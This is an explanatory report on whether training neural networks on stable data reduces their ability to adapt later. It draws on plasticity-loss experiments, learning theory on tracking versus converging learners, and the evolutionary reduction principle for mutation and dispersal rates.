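# Does Training on a Stable Distribution Make Models Worse at Adapting to Change?

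## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning fits a program's adjustable numbers, its weights, to data. Usually, a developer collects a dataset, feeds a neural network small random batches from it, and after each batch adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error. The dataset stays the same throughout. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* as the predominant way of training deep networks. It is an open question whether training this way leaves a network less able to adapt when the data later change. The suspicion that it might parallels a line of evolutionary theory which holds that stable environments disfavour variation.

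*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models have anything like the human critical period, after which a second language becomes harder to learn. The experiment used two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with 137 and 125 million weights. Each model went through 600 million tokens (word fragments) of German or Finnish six times, then switched abruptly to the same amount of English. A comparison group trained on both languages in alternating batches from the first step. The models that started English late ended up as good at it as the comparison group, or slightly better. When each phase was extended from six passes to 48, the two groups were about level, though there was only one run per condition at that length. When English came first and German or Finnish second,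 the models lost almost all of their English.

Image classifiers have given a less favorable result. In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the whole collection. This network classified unseen photographs less accurately than one trained on the whole collection from random weights. With one common training rule, five to ten passes through the first half were enough to produce this gap, even though both halves came from the same distribution. This result does not directly contradict the earlier one, because the teams used different measures and baselines.

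### Stable data and shifted data

A source of data is stationary, or stable, if its statistics do not change during training. Write p(x, y) for the probability that the source produces input x together with label y. A distribution shift is a difference between p and the distribution q that supplies the data the system meets later. Since p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y|x), and also p(y)p(x|y), one factor can change while another holds still. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact formulas for the standard types:

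- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pixels differ.
- **Label shift** changes how common each label is: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y). A disease becomes more frequent but looks the same in each patient. Hodge and colleagues also put the arrival of an entirely new class here.
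- **Concept shift** changes the right answer for the same input: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), while q(x) = p(x). Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, mention the word "sick", which used to mean ill and can now also mean "cool".

The move from German to English is closest to covariate shift, because English text was new to the model but the way English sentences continue had not changed. An agent that acts in an environment has no labels to shift, so Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in what the agent observes, such as nightfall, from changes in how the environment responds, such as a different coefficient of friction on a car's tyres. The second kind changes the task more fully, because the same action now has different consequences.

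Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained network on new data, usually much less of it. Berariu and colleagues point out that this practice rests on a rarely stated assumption that earlier training does not lower the performance a network can reach on a later task. Developers train large systems once, at great expense, and then either deploy them with frozen weights or fine-tune them. Deployment with frozen weights relies on what Hodge and colleagues call the "closed-world assumption", that the data at run time will come from the training distribution. This assumption fails, for example, when someone ships a car built for American roads to Britain. If long training on stable data also reduces a network's capacity to learn, fine-tuning is a weaker remedy than it looks, and the alternative is to train again from scratch, which Berariu and colleagues recommend where saving the old data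 is feasible.

### Three abilities under one name

"Adaptability" can mean that a model performs well on shifted data without further training. To measure this, a tester freezes the weights and compares the model's scores on shifted and familiar data.

Adapting can also mean in-context learning, where the weights stay frozen but the input contains examples of the task. For example, a model has adapted in context if it can decode an invented cipher only after reading five solved lines. This kind of adaptation is measured by how far the error falls as more examples are added to the input. With in-weights learning, by contrast, training has stored the answer in the weights, and the examples add little.

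The remaining ability is learning through more weight updates. Researchers call this the network's plasticity, and testing it requires training the network further.

A single model can look quite different depending on which of these a test measures. Constantinescu and colleagues tested how well their models retained English after training switched to another language. One test, BLiMP, checks whether a frozen model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Another, GLUE, is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the tester fine-tunes all the weights on each task before scoring. The BLiMP scores fell further than the GLUE scores. The team thinks this is probably because fine-tuning for GLUE lets the model learn from English again.

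### Measuring plasticity

"Cannot learn any more" is ambiguous. Berariu and colleagues distinguish between a network that can no longer fit the new training data, one that can fit them but needs more data or more steps, and one that fits them perfectly but does worse on unseen examples. Their own classifier had the last problem. Liu and Mou use a coarser division into trainability (whether the network can reduce its training loss) and generalisability (whether what it learns carries over to new examples).

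For trainability the standard instrument is a probe. The experimenter copies the network at some point in its training, gives the copy an unrelated task, runs a fixed number of update steps and looks at how much of the initial loss has gone. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

P(θ) = [L(θ) − L(U(θ, T))] / L(θ)

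where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the probe task and U(θ, T) for the weights after T update steps. If the loss starts at 2.0 and stands at 0.5 after T steps, plasticity is 0.75. The value can come out negative, when progress on one batch undoes progress on another, and Bordne and Biedenkapp then set it to zero.

The probe task must be chosen carefully because the measure divides by the starting loss. Suppose a pretrained network starts a related task with a loss of 1.0, a fresh one starts with 2.0, and both finish at 0.5. The pretrained network has removed half its loss and the fresh one three quarters, even though they perform equally well at the end. Bordne and Biedenkapp avoid this problem by building the targets from the network's own current outputs plus a random offset for each input, so every network starts the probe with about the same loss.

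An earlier version comes from Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They gave networks two thousand steps to learn a rapidly oscillating function of a randomly initialised network's output. For the score, they subtracted the final loss from a constant baseline instead of taking a share. Loss of plasticity is the drop in this score since initialisation, so the baseline cancels out. Both versions compare the network with a fresh one of the same design.

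Neither version accounts for some networks being too small for some tasks. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) therefore counts only the excess achievable loss, meaning the loss above the lowest value that any setting of the weights could reach, and averages the share removed over a range of tasks. If the lowest reachable loss is 0.4 in the example above, the network has removed 1.5 out of a possible 1.6, or 94 per cent. This definition is cleaner because a network isn't counted as rigid just for being small, but it is harder to apply because the lowest reachable loss is usually unknown for a real network and a real task.

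Random targets contain no pattern to generalise from, so a probe that uses them measures only trainability. The classifier that Berariu and colleagues trained could still reach zero training error, so such a probe might well have detected no problem.

Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with forgetting, the loss of performance on old data after training on new data. The German and English models forgot nearly everything but learned the new language without trouble. Constantinescu and colleagues then added elastic weight consolidation at the moment of the switch, a term in the loss that penalises moving the weights that mattered for the first language. The models kept a good part of that language but became much worse at learning English, so a network that retains old knowledge well may do so because it has stopped changing.

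Training in stages does some damage that is separate from forgetting and loss of plasticity. Hess and colleagues split image datasets at random into four chunks with identical statistics and trained a network on one chunk after another. They stored a copy of the network after each stage, so that no features would be lost, and pooled the features of all the copies. The pooled features still did worse than those of a network that kept training on all the data collected so far. Hess and colleagues attribute the difference to the staged network never having trained on the chunks together. Treating the whole gap between a staged network and one trained on everything at once as loss of plasticity therefore overstates that loss. They measure plasticity loss more narrowly, as the gap between the network that keeps training on a growing pool and a new network trained from scratch on the full pool.

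### What "selects against" could mean

The claim that stable training selects against adaptability has three readings, and they call for different remedies.

The *penalty* reading is that staying adaptable lowers performance on the training data. For example, an agent that keeps trying actions it has already found to be poor gets less reward than one that has stopped, so training removes the habit. The *neglect* reading is that adaptability doesn't affect the loss, so if noise or routine shrinking of the weights wears it down, no update restores it. The *side effect* reading is that the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes, damages adaptability.

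Lyle and colleagues give a clear example of a side effect. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then replaced the labels with new random ones. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each step using running averages of past gradients. After the sudden change those averages were out of date, so the steps were far too large and most of the network's units became permanently inactive. Adjusting two of Adam's constants prevented this. The loss function was the same with and without the adjustment, so a trade-off with performance cannot explain why the units became inactive.

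The most direct way to distinguish the readings is to vary how much a network must give up to stay adaptable, for instance by comparing a network that has spare capacity with one that has none. Two further manipulations help with the cases this comparison leaves undecided.

| Reading | If adaptability is free | If the training data change now and then | If the optimiser changes but the final loss does not |
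|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | It holds | It falls less, provided the change rewards it by more than it costs | It falls about as much |
| Neglect | It still falls | It holds or recovers | It falls more or less, depending on how much drift the optimiser adds |
| Side effect | It still falls | It falls as much, or more | It falls by a different amount |

All three could operate at once in the same network, so an experiment is more likely to yield proportions than a winner.

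The middle column matters because most known cases of plasticity loss come from training on changing data. Lyle and colleagues say the loss appears most robustly when the relation between inputs and targets shifts over time and the network has to overwrite its earlier predictions. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates the loss over a sequence of thousands of image tasks, and describes the loss that Berariu and colleagues found in a stationary setting as small. This evidence seems to count against the idea that training on stable data makes networks rigid, and to fit the side-effect reading better than the other two. But it can't settle the question without a comparison to a network trained for just as long on stable data.

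### What a fair test compares

A fair test trains two copies of one network design for the same number of updates, one on stable data and the other on changing data. Both copies then train on the same new data, as does a third copy that starts from fresh random weights. If the stable copy learns the new data worse than the fresh one, long training has done some harm. Stability is the cause only if the stable copy also learns worse than the copy trained on changing data.

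Differences in data variety and learning rate can distort the comparison. Changing data are usually also more varied, and variety may itself help. Both copies should therefore draw on the same pool of data, shuffled for one and in successive blocks for the other. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and many training recipes shrink it towards the end. A network that starts the new phase with a tiny learning rate will learn slowly whatever the state of its weights, so all copies should restart with the same learning rate and a clean optimiser. Constantinescu and colleagues and Berariu and colleagues both reset the optimiser at the switch.

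Existing experiments tend to include only part of this design. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then trained all of them on the full set for 70 more. The classifier trained on the full set throughout controls for length of training, but none of the others went through a series of changes before the test. Liu and Mou vary only how abruptly the benchmark switches from one task to the next. This isolates the effect of abruptness, but it leaves out the case where the task never changes.

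The language experiment carefully matched the amount of text in each language, but its comparison group trained on a constant mixture of two languages, which is also a stable distribution. The models trained only on English beat both groups, though they had twice as much English text. No model trained on several languages in turn before English. The experiment is good evidence that one long stable phase need not prevent a network from learning something new, but it does not show whether a network with a more varied history would have learned English even better.

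## What learning theory says about converging and tracking

It is hard to test fairly how stable data affect a neural network, but for some simpler learners the effect can be calculated. A learner converges if its estimate settles as data accumulate, and it tracks if it keeps adjusting the estimate at a steady rate. In the three problems below, the best learner for a fixed world converges and then responds very slowly when the world changes.

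### Estimating a mean

Suppose a learner receives noisy measurements of an unknown number, one at a time, and the noise has variance σ². If the number never changes, the obvious estimate is the average of all the measurements so far. The learner can update this average without storing the old measurements. When the n-th measurement x arrives,

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n)(x − old estimate)

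The factor 1/n is the step size, and it shrinks because each new measurement is a smaller share of the evidence. After 1,000 measurements the average has a variance of 0.001σ², and no other unbiased weighting of the same measurements gives a lower variance.

If the true value jumps from 0 to 1 after those 1,000 measurements, the expected average after m more is m/(1,000 + m). It takes another 1,000 measurements to get halfway to the new value and 9,000 to get nine tenths of the way. The delay grows in proportion to the stable phase, so after a million measurements at the old value, getting halfway would take another million.

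A tracking learner replaces 1/n with a constant, say 0.05. Its expected estimate m measurements after the jump is 1 − 0.95^m, which passes one half at the 14th measurement and nine tenths at the 45th, however long the quiet phase lasted. But the estimate never stops fluctuating. Its variance settles at 0.05/(2 − 0.05) times σ², or about 0.026σ², roughly 26 times that of the average after 1,000 measurements.

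That ratio exaggerates the constant step's disadvantage. When a learner uses its estimate to predict the next measurement, its expected squared error is 1.026σ² with the constant step and 1.001σ² with the average. The difference is only 2.5 per cent because most of the error is noise that no estimate can remove. If σ is 1, the constant step's jitter adds a squared error of about 26 per thousand measurements. In the thousand measurements after the jump, the average accumulates about 500 and the constant step about 36. The average's extra error from one jump of this size therefore equals the constant step's extra error over some eighteen thousand measurements without a jump. Still, a procedure that chose the step size purely by its error on a long stable stream would choose the shrinking one, so this is a small but genuine case of the penalty reading.

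The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity that moves, gives the right step size for a given rate of change. It assumes that the true value takes a random step of variance q between measurements, and that each measurement has noise of variance r. Let P be the filter's uncertainty about the true value just before a measurement, expressed as a variance. The filter then does the following at each measurement:

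- It computes the gain K = P/(P + r), which is its step size, and moves the estimate by K times the difference between the measurement and the old estimate.
- It reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)P, because it has learned something.
- It adds q, because the true value may have moved before the next measurement.

With no drift (q = 0) and no prior knowledge, the gain runs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which reproduces the ordinary average. With drift, the uncertainty P stops falling when each measurement removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds, at P² = q(P + r). For q = 0.01 and r = 1, this gives P ≈ 0.105 and a gain of about 0.095. The filter then moves halfway to a new value in seven measurements. By the same formula, with r = 1, a constant step of 0.05 is right for a drift variance of about 0.0026.

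The formula for K does not include the measurements, so a filter built with q = 0.01 would keep its gain of 0.095 through a million measurements of something that never moved. Stable data make this kind of learner rigid only if its designer assumed a fixed world, or if the learner estimates q from the data and gets zero. The random-walk assumption can also help in practice. Phua and Fitch (2007), in *Tracking Value Function Dynamics to Improve Reinforcement Learning*, used a Kalman filter of this kind to follow an agent's changing estimates of future reward and reported faster learning than with previous methods.

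A learner can also avoid much of the trade-off by monitoring its own errors. Suppose it compares its ordinary average with the mean of the last 20 measurements, and starts afresh if the two differ by more than four standard errors. With σ = 1, the mean of 20 measurements has a standard error of about 0.22, so a jump of 1 will more likely than not trigger a restart within 20 measurements. The chance of a false alarm over a thousand measurements without a jump is at most about 6 per cent. This method works here because the measurements keep arriving whatever the learner does. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a proposal for agents that never stop learning, includes the related idea that an agent that can slow its learning about the parts of its environment that look stable can also speed it up when they start to change.

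### Weighting experts

In the second problem, a learner combines the predictions of n experts, which can be people, formulas or other programs. Each expert i has a weight v_i, the weights sum to one, and the learner predicts the weighted average. After each round it sees the outcome and every expert's loss L_i. Exponential weighting then applies

v_i ← v_i e^(−ηL_i) / Σ_j v_j e^(−ηL_j)

where η sets how strongly losses count. If one expert is best throughout, this works extremely well. When the loss is logarithmic, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best of N experts by at most ln N, however many rounds they play, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note.

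Suppose a learner with η = 0.5 follows two experts, A and B. For 1,000 rounds A is right and B is wrong by 1, and then they swap. Each round before the swap multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by e^0.5, so B's weight falls to about e^(−500). Each round after the swap divides the ratio by the same factor, so the weights take another 1,000 rounds to become equal again. Under squared error, the learner's total loss over those second 1,000 rounds is nearly 1,000.

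Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, gave a simple remedy called fixed share. After the update above, every expert gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the learner redistributes it. In the version that Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, describe, the redistribution is uniform:

v_i ← (1 − α)v_i + α/n

With α = 0.01 and two experts, B's weight stops falling at about 0.013, where the share it receives each round balances what it loses. After the swap, it rises to 0.025, 0.046 and 0.078, and passes one half in the eighth round. The learner's total loss from the swap is about 6.5. With a hundred experts, B would start from a lower weight and need 16 rounds, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of experts and does not depend on the length of the stable phase.

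Fixed share also adds some error when nothing changes. In this example, a weight of 0.013 on the wrong expert adds less than 0.0002 to the squared error per round. The worst-case guarantee weakens more. For squared loss and this learner, exponential weighting loses at most 1.4 more than the better expert over 1,000 stable rounds, while Bousquet and Warmuth's bound for fixed share is about 21. Most of the difference comes from a term of ln(1/(1 − α)) for every round without a switch. A smaller α reduces this term but increases the one for each switch, ln(1/α). Herbster and Warmuth showed that when α matches the frequency of switches, the extra loss over T rounds with k switches is of order k log n + k log(T/k).

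The learner doesn't need to know the right α in advance. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune it automatically, and the added loss is no more than that of estimating a coin's bias from its tosses. The learner in effect estimates how often its environment changes, as a Kalman filter could estimate q.

Where the redistributed weight goes also matters. If the best expert keeps switching among a few members of a large pool, Bousquet and Warmuth's learner does better by returning some weight to its own past weightings instead of to all experts equally. An expert that once did well then recovers faster than one that never did. Robinson and Herbster's *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* later improved the guarantees for this setting with a linear-time algorithm. Remembering old solutions helps these methods adapt quickly,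 whereas in the language models from the previous section, protecting the first language made the second harder to learn.

Both updates have biological counterparts. If v_i is the share of type i in a population and e^(−ηL_i) is its fitness, exponential weighting becomes the replicator equation, in which each type grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average. Fixed share adds mutation, since a fraction α of each generation changes to a type drawn at random. *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates* (Warmuth, 2010) makes this comparison directly. The blessing is that good types grow exponentially, and the curse is that the others vanish too quickly to be available when conditions change. In theory a weight of e^(−500) can still recover, but a type that rare in a finite population is extinct.

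### Choosing what to observe

In both problems so far, the learner sees all the relevant evidence whatever it does, but an agent that has to act usually sees only the evidence its actions reveal. The simplest model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly pulls one of K arms and sees only the random reward from that arm. Its regret is the expected difference between the total reward it would have received by always pulling the best arm and the total it did receive.

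UCB-1, a standard policy for fixed rewards, computes an optimistic estimate for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest one. The estimate is the arm's average reward plus a margin proportional to √(log t / N), where t is the current round and N is the number of times the policy has pulled that arm. The margin is larger for rarely pulled arms, so the policy keeps trying them, but less and less often. Over T rounds, UCB-1 pulls each inferior arm about log T times, so its regret grows as log T, the best possible rate for a stationary problem.

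Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that low regret of this kind has a cost. Start from a stationary problem in which arm 1 is the best and arm K is worse. Divide the T rounds into equal blocks and pick one block at random. During that block alone, arm K pays rewards from a different distribution whose mean is higher than arm 1's. Write R for the policy's expected regret in the original problem and R* for its expected regret in the altered one, averaged over the choice of block. Then, for a suitable block length,

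R* ≥ C · T / R

where C is a positive constant that depends on the reward distributions and not on T. The bound holds for every policy, including randomised ones, that tries arm K neither too rarely nor too often in the original problem. To be exact, its expected number of pulls there must lie between 64/(9D) and T/(4D), where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new rewards of arm K, measures how much evidence one pull gives that the arm has changed.

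The proof depends on how little a policy can learn about an arm it seldom tries:

1. Suppose the policy pulls arm K about N times over the whole T rounds of the original problem. Garivier and Moulines choose the block length, proportional to T/N, so that an average block contains only a small fixed number of these pulls.
2. The only evidence of the change comes from pulls of arm K inside the altered block. The total evidence is D times the expected number of those pulls, and with so few of them the policy can't reliably tell the altered problem from the original.
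3. It therefore behaves much as it would have done without the change, and for a fixed fraction of the block it fails to pull what is now the best arm. That costs it an amount proportional to the block length, T/N.
4. Each pull of arm K in the original problem cost the policy the gap between arm 1 and arm K, so N is at most R divided by that gap. Substituting this for N gives the bound.

The product of R, the regret in the stationary problem, and R*, the regret in the altered problem, is at least C · T. For UCB-1, R is of order log T, so R* is at least of order T/log T. Ignoring constants, if R is about 9 at T = 10,000, R* is at least about 1,100. At a million rounds, the figures are about 14 and 72,000. The bound also means that, for any policy, the larger of R and R* is at least of order √T, so no policy can have logarithmic regret in the stationary problem and near-logarithmic regret in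 the altered one.

The theorem covers only the case in which a neglected arm improves. If the arm that the policy already favours gets worse, every pull provides fresh evidence. UCB-1 can still respond slowly, but for a different reason, as a simulation by Garivier and Moulines shows. It had three arms and ran for 10,000 rounds. The first arm paid out 50 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The third paid out 40 per cent of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid out 90 per cent of the time. UCB-1 responded quickly to the improvement, because it had tried the third arm so seldom that its margin was wide. When the third arm fell back, the policy took a very long time to return to the first, because the third arm's long record of good rewards kept its average high, as in the averaging example. Ignoring the margins, an average of 0.9 over 2,000 pulls needs 8,000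 more pulls at 0.4 to fall to 0.5.

UCB-1 can be modified to rely less on old rewards. Sliding-window UCB computes its averages and margins from only the last τ rounds, and discounted UCB gives older rewards geometrically smaller weights. If the number of changes Υ and the horizon T are known in advance, sliding-window UCB can keep its regret to order √(ΥT log T) and discounted UCB to order √(ΥT) · log T. With a fixed number of changes, both are within a logarithmic factor of the √T limit. EXP3.S, which adapts fixed share to bandits, has a guarantee of about the same order as sliding-window UCB, but it did worse than both UCB variants in the simulation.

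These policies do worse when the problem is stationary. A window of length τ discards older evidence that the inferior arms are bad, so the policy has to keep retrying them, about (T/τ) log τ times each over T rounds. If T is 10,000 and the window is tuned for a few changes, each inferior arm is retried on the order of √(T log T) times, or roughly 300. If changes arrive at a constant rate r per round, no fixed window prevents regret from growing in proportion to T, and the regret guarantee becomes T√(−r log r). When there are no changes, the best window is the entire history, which turns the policy back into UCB-1.

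A policy that restarts when it detects a change avoids being held back by old averages, as it did for the mean, but it can't detect a change in an arm it doesn't pull, so it must spend some rounds checking. Suppose it tries an inferior arm in a fraction p of rounds, each try loses 0.1 in reward, and the arm may at some point become better than the current favourite by 0.4. If the policy needs ten pulls to recognise the improvement, it loses 0.1pT from checking and 0.4 × 10/p from the delay. For T = 10,000, the total loss is lowest, at roughly 126, when p is about 0.063, or one round in 16. For a horizon a hundred times longer, the lowest total is ten times higher, so it grows as √T, as the theorem requires.

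### Tracking in a world that never changes

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) presents a stationary problem on which a tracking learner beats every converging one. So the tradeoff that the three problems suggest, in which tracking hurts a learner in stable times and helps it when things change, doesn't always hold.

*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes a version of the problem in which an agent wanders at random around a ring of twenty positions, ten black and ten white. The agent occasionally looks at the colour of its position, and before each look it predicts the probability of seeing black. The ring never changes. The agent's only memory is a number, w, which it converts into a probability with the logistic function. After each look, it adjusts w by a step size times the prediction error.

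Black and white are equally common, so with the best fixed value of w the agent always predicts one half, for an average loss of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2). A large constant step size does much better, because an agent that has just seen black is probably still in the black half. The best constant step size reduced the loss to 0.10 when the agent looked on 80 per cent of time steps, 0.24 when it looked on 50 per cent, and 0.45 when it looked on 20 per cent. Extremely large step sizes did worse than the fixed prediction, because they made the agent overconfident and slow to correct itself after crossing into the other half.

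Tracking can do better here because the agent has too little memory to represent its world. The rule connecting position to colour is fixed, but the agent can't see its position, and no single value of w is right for both halves of the ring. The best value therefore changes each time the agent crosses a boundary. Tracking also requires the agent to see its observations in order. Shuffling them would make the last colour useless for predicting the next, and a constant prediction of 0.5 would again be best. This limits what the example implies about ordinary neural-network training, which shuffles its data on purpose. A larger learner that received the last colour as an input could also do well on the ring without changing its weights, much as a language model uses examples in its input.

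Koop also let the agent adjust its own step size, with a method that raises or lowers it according to how past adjustments have affected the error. From starting values between 0.1 and 10, the step size settled between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range that worked best when she set it by hand. So when the step size started too low, optimisation on a stationary problem made the agent readier to change, which is the opposite of what we would expect on the penalty reading.

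The evidence from a larger problem, Go on a five-by-five board, is less clear. Koop compared two programs that judged positions by the same kinds of local pattern. One learned fixed weights for the patterns from 250,000 games against itself. The other started each game with no knowledge and, before every move, learned from 10,000 simulated games that began at the current position. The second program won 62.5 per cent of their games with the simplest patterns and 86.5 per cent with the richest, and it used less than half the computing time. Koop calls the wider gap slightly surprising, because richer patterns should have narrowed it if limited capacity were the full explanation. She suggests that with richer patterns both programs come close to perfect play, where a small advantage is enough to win. The second program's simulations also let it look ahead, which the first program didn't do,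 so some of its advantage may come from that rather than from tracking.

The two kinds of learning may work best together. Koop reports tests in which David Silver ran a related program against GnuGo, an established Go program, at GnuGo's weakest setting. The related program won 5 per cent of games with long-term weights alone, 18 per cent with weights learned during the game, and 32 per cent with both.

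### Applying the results to deep networks

A deep network trained by gradient descent is not an optimal learner in any of these senses, so the results apply to it only partly. The average becomes slow to change because n has grown, and resetting n to a small number restores its original speed. A network whose learning rate shrinks during training slows down for the same reason, and raising the rate again should undo the effect. But the classifier that Berariu and colleagues trained in two stages fell short even with a reset optimiser, so the cause must have been something in the weights themselves, which a theory of optimal step sizes does not cover.

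The theory is more useful for the optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and both are constant-step trackers. With the usual settings, the first moves halfway to a new level in 7 updates and the second in 693. After an abrupt change, the average of squares, which should limit the size of the steps, therefore lags far behind the average of gradients, which drives them. This fits the oversized steps that Lyle and colleagues observed, and the damage comes from the mismatch in speed between the two averages.

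The bandit bound applies most directly because it assumes nothing about how a policy works. It covers a deep network that chooses actions and learns only from their rewards, however easily the network's weights can change. Such a network is limited by missing information, so it needs to keep exploring. Developers often encourage this with entropy bonuses, which are extra rewards for spreading probability over several actions. The bound doesn't apply to supervised training, because the data a network receives there don't depend on its predictions.

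The size of the penalty for a real network is still an open question. The mean estimator adjusts only one number, so making it more responsive to new data also makes its estimate noisier when the data is stable. A network with millions of weights may be able to fit stable data just as well while staying easy to retrain. If so, any rigidity would have to arise because training did nothing to prevent it, or as a side effect of the optimiser.

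## What evolutionary theory says about variation in stable environments

Population geneticists have long studied how a stable environment affects the sources of variation in a population. Much of this work concerns modifier genes, which do not directly affect survival but change how often other genes mutate, how often chromosomes exchange segments (recombination) or how often offspring move elsewhere (migration, or dispersal). In the 1970s Marc Feldman and his coworkers analysed models of all three and found that, near equilibrium, modifiers spread if they lowered these rates and died out if they raised them. Geneticists call this the reduction principle, and it is the most developed version of the claim that stability selects against variation.

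### Why lower rates spread

Suppose most members of an asexual population carry a version of a gene, A, that suits their environment, and one in a hundred of their offspring mutates to a worse version. A modifier that cuts the mutation rate to one in a thousand then appears in a few A carriers. Their lineage keeps 99.9 per cent of its offspring as A instead of 99 per cent, so it grows about 0.9 per cent faster per generation than the rest. If the lineage starts as a thousandth of the population, it reaches half after about 760 generations. The modifier spreads because its carriers' descendants inherit a working gene more reliably, even though it doesn't benefit the carriers themselves.

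Altenberg (2011), in *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments*, traces the general result to a theorem by Sam Karlin, who was working on a different question and did not notice that it explained the reduction principle. Let D be a diagonal matrix of the rates at which different types multiply. Let M contain the probabilities that offspring of one type become another, and let α be the share of offspring exposed to M, while the others keep their parent's type. The long-run growth of the lineage is then

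ρ(α) = the largest eigenvalue of [(1 − α)I + αM]D

where I is the identity matrix. Karlin proved that ρ falls as α rises, unless all types multiply equally fast. The types can also be places. Suppose each individual leaves two offspring in a good patch and one in a poor patch. If no offspring ever moves, the lineage eventually doubles every generation. If 10 per cent of offspring switch patches, its growth factor drops to 1.82, and if half of them switch, it drops to 1.5. Good patches hold more individuals, so a typical migrant leaves a good patch for a worse one.

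The principle doesn't require lower rates to be good for the population. Feldman and others showed that a gene reducing recombination spreads even in a case where less recombination lowers the population's mean fitness. This contradicts an earlier suggestion by Karlin and a colleague that a modifier spreads only if it raises mean fitness. In this report's terms, producing more variation carries a penalty, because the lineage loses offspring in the present environment, however useful the variation might be later.

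Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017), in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination*, gave the most general proof. It allows any number of versions of the genes under selection and a modifier anywhere in the genome, but it assumes that selection acts through survival, stays constant, and has brought the population close to equilibrium. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* adds that the population must be large and mate at random. Under those conditions, some modifier can displace any rate except the lowest possible one, which is typically zero.

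Karlin's theorem also requires the modifier to scale all the transition probabilities equally. In biological terms, this means that at most one event alters the genotype during reproduction, and the modifier controls the probability of that event (*An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, 2009).

### Where the reduction principle fails

Regular change in the environment can reverse the result. Suppose the environment switches every n generations between two states, each of which nearly eliminates the type suited to the other. A lineage then needs a mutation at each switch and none in between. With mutation rate μ, its success per period is proportional to μ(1 − μ)^(n−1), which is largest at μ = 1/n. If the environment switches every 20 generations, the best rate is 5 per cent. Genetic models with regular, symmetric switching give the same optimum, and a modifier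 that raises the mutation rate can spread in a population whose rate is much lower. As n grows, 1/n approaches zero and the reduction principle holds again. Carja, Liberman and Feldman (2014), in *Evolution in changing environments*, extended such models to random and asymmetric changes and found that mutation, recombination and migration rates evolve in similar ways.

Environmental change may have to be fast to select for more dispersal. Altenberg analyses a model by McNamara and Dall in which many patches switch independently between two states that last τ₁ and τ₂ generations on average. More dispersal evolves only if 1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂ is greater than 1, for example if both states last less than two generations. Change is then so fast that a patch good for the parents is less likely than a random patch to be good for their offspring. With slower change, offspring still do better on average by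 staying, and selection continues to reduce dispersal.

The principle can also fail in a constant environment. A population in which beneficial mutations are still arriving is not at equilibrium, so the proof does not apply to it. Even near equilibrium, a modifier may control only one of several processes that alter what offspring inherit, and the rate of that process may then evolve to increase. Altenberg calls this exception the principle of partial control. For instance, some models in which mutation continues alongside recombination favour more recombination, and one theory of the evolution of sex builds on them.

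In simulations, more environmental change does not always produce more adaptability. *An Individual-Based Diploid Model Predicts Limited Conditions* considers a modifier that makes gene expression more random. The modifier was beneficial only when selection was strong, the environment switched often and the modifier had a large effect, partly because the population could already adapt using its existing genetic variants. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, self-copying computer programs that had evolved under one intermediate rate of change later adapted faster, at a range of rates, than those that had evolved under slower or faster change. Another simulation study, described in AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025), found that changing the environment helped some populations reach higher fitness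 and hindered others.

### Why mutation rates stop above zero

Real mutation rates are low but never zero. Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis, proposed in 2010, explains why selection doesn't lower them further. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favors lower mutation rates. But each further reduction brings a smaller advantage, and eventually the advantage is too small for selection to overcome genetic drift, the random fluctuation of gene frequencies in a finite population.

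A rough calculation shows where the barrier lies. In the asexual example, a modifier that halves a mutation rate of μ gains an advantage of about μ/2. Drift dominates selection when this advantage is well below 1/N, where N is the effective population size. If N is 10,000 and one birth in 10,000 carries a new harmful mutation, halving the rate gains an advantage of 0.00005, which is half of 1/N. Because 1/N is smaller in larger populations, they should evolve lower mutation rates. Errors in copying DNA into RNA do not seem to follow this pattern, since Traverse and Ochman (2016) found nearly equal error rates in *E. coli* and in two symbiotic bacteria with much smaller populations.

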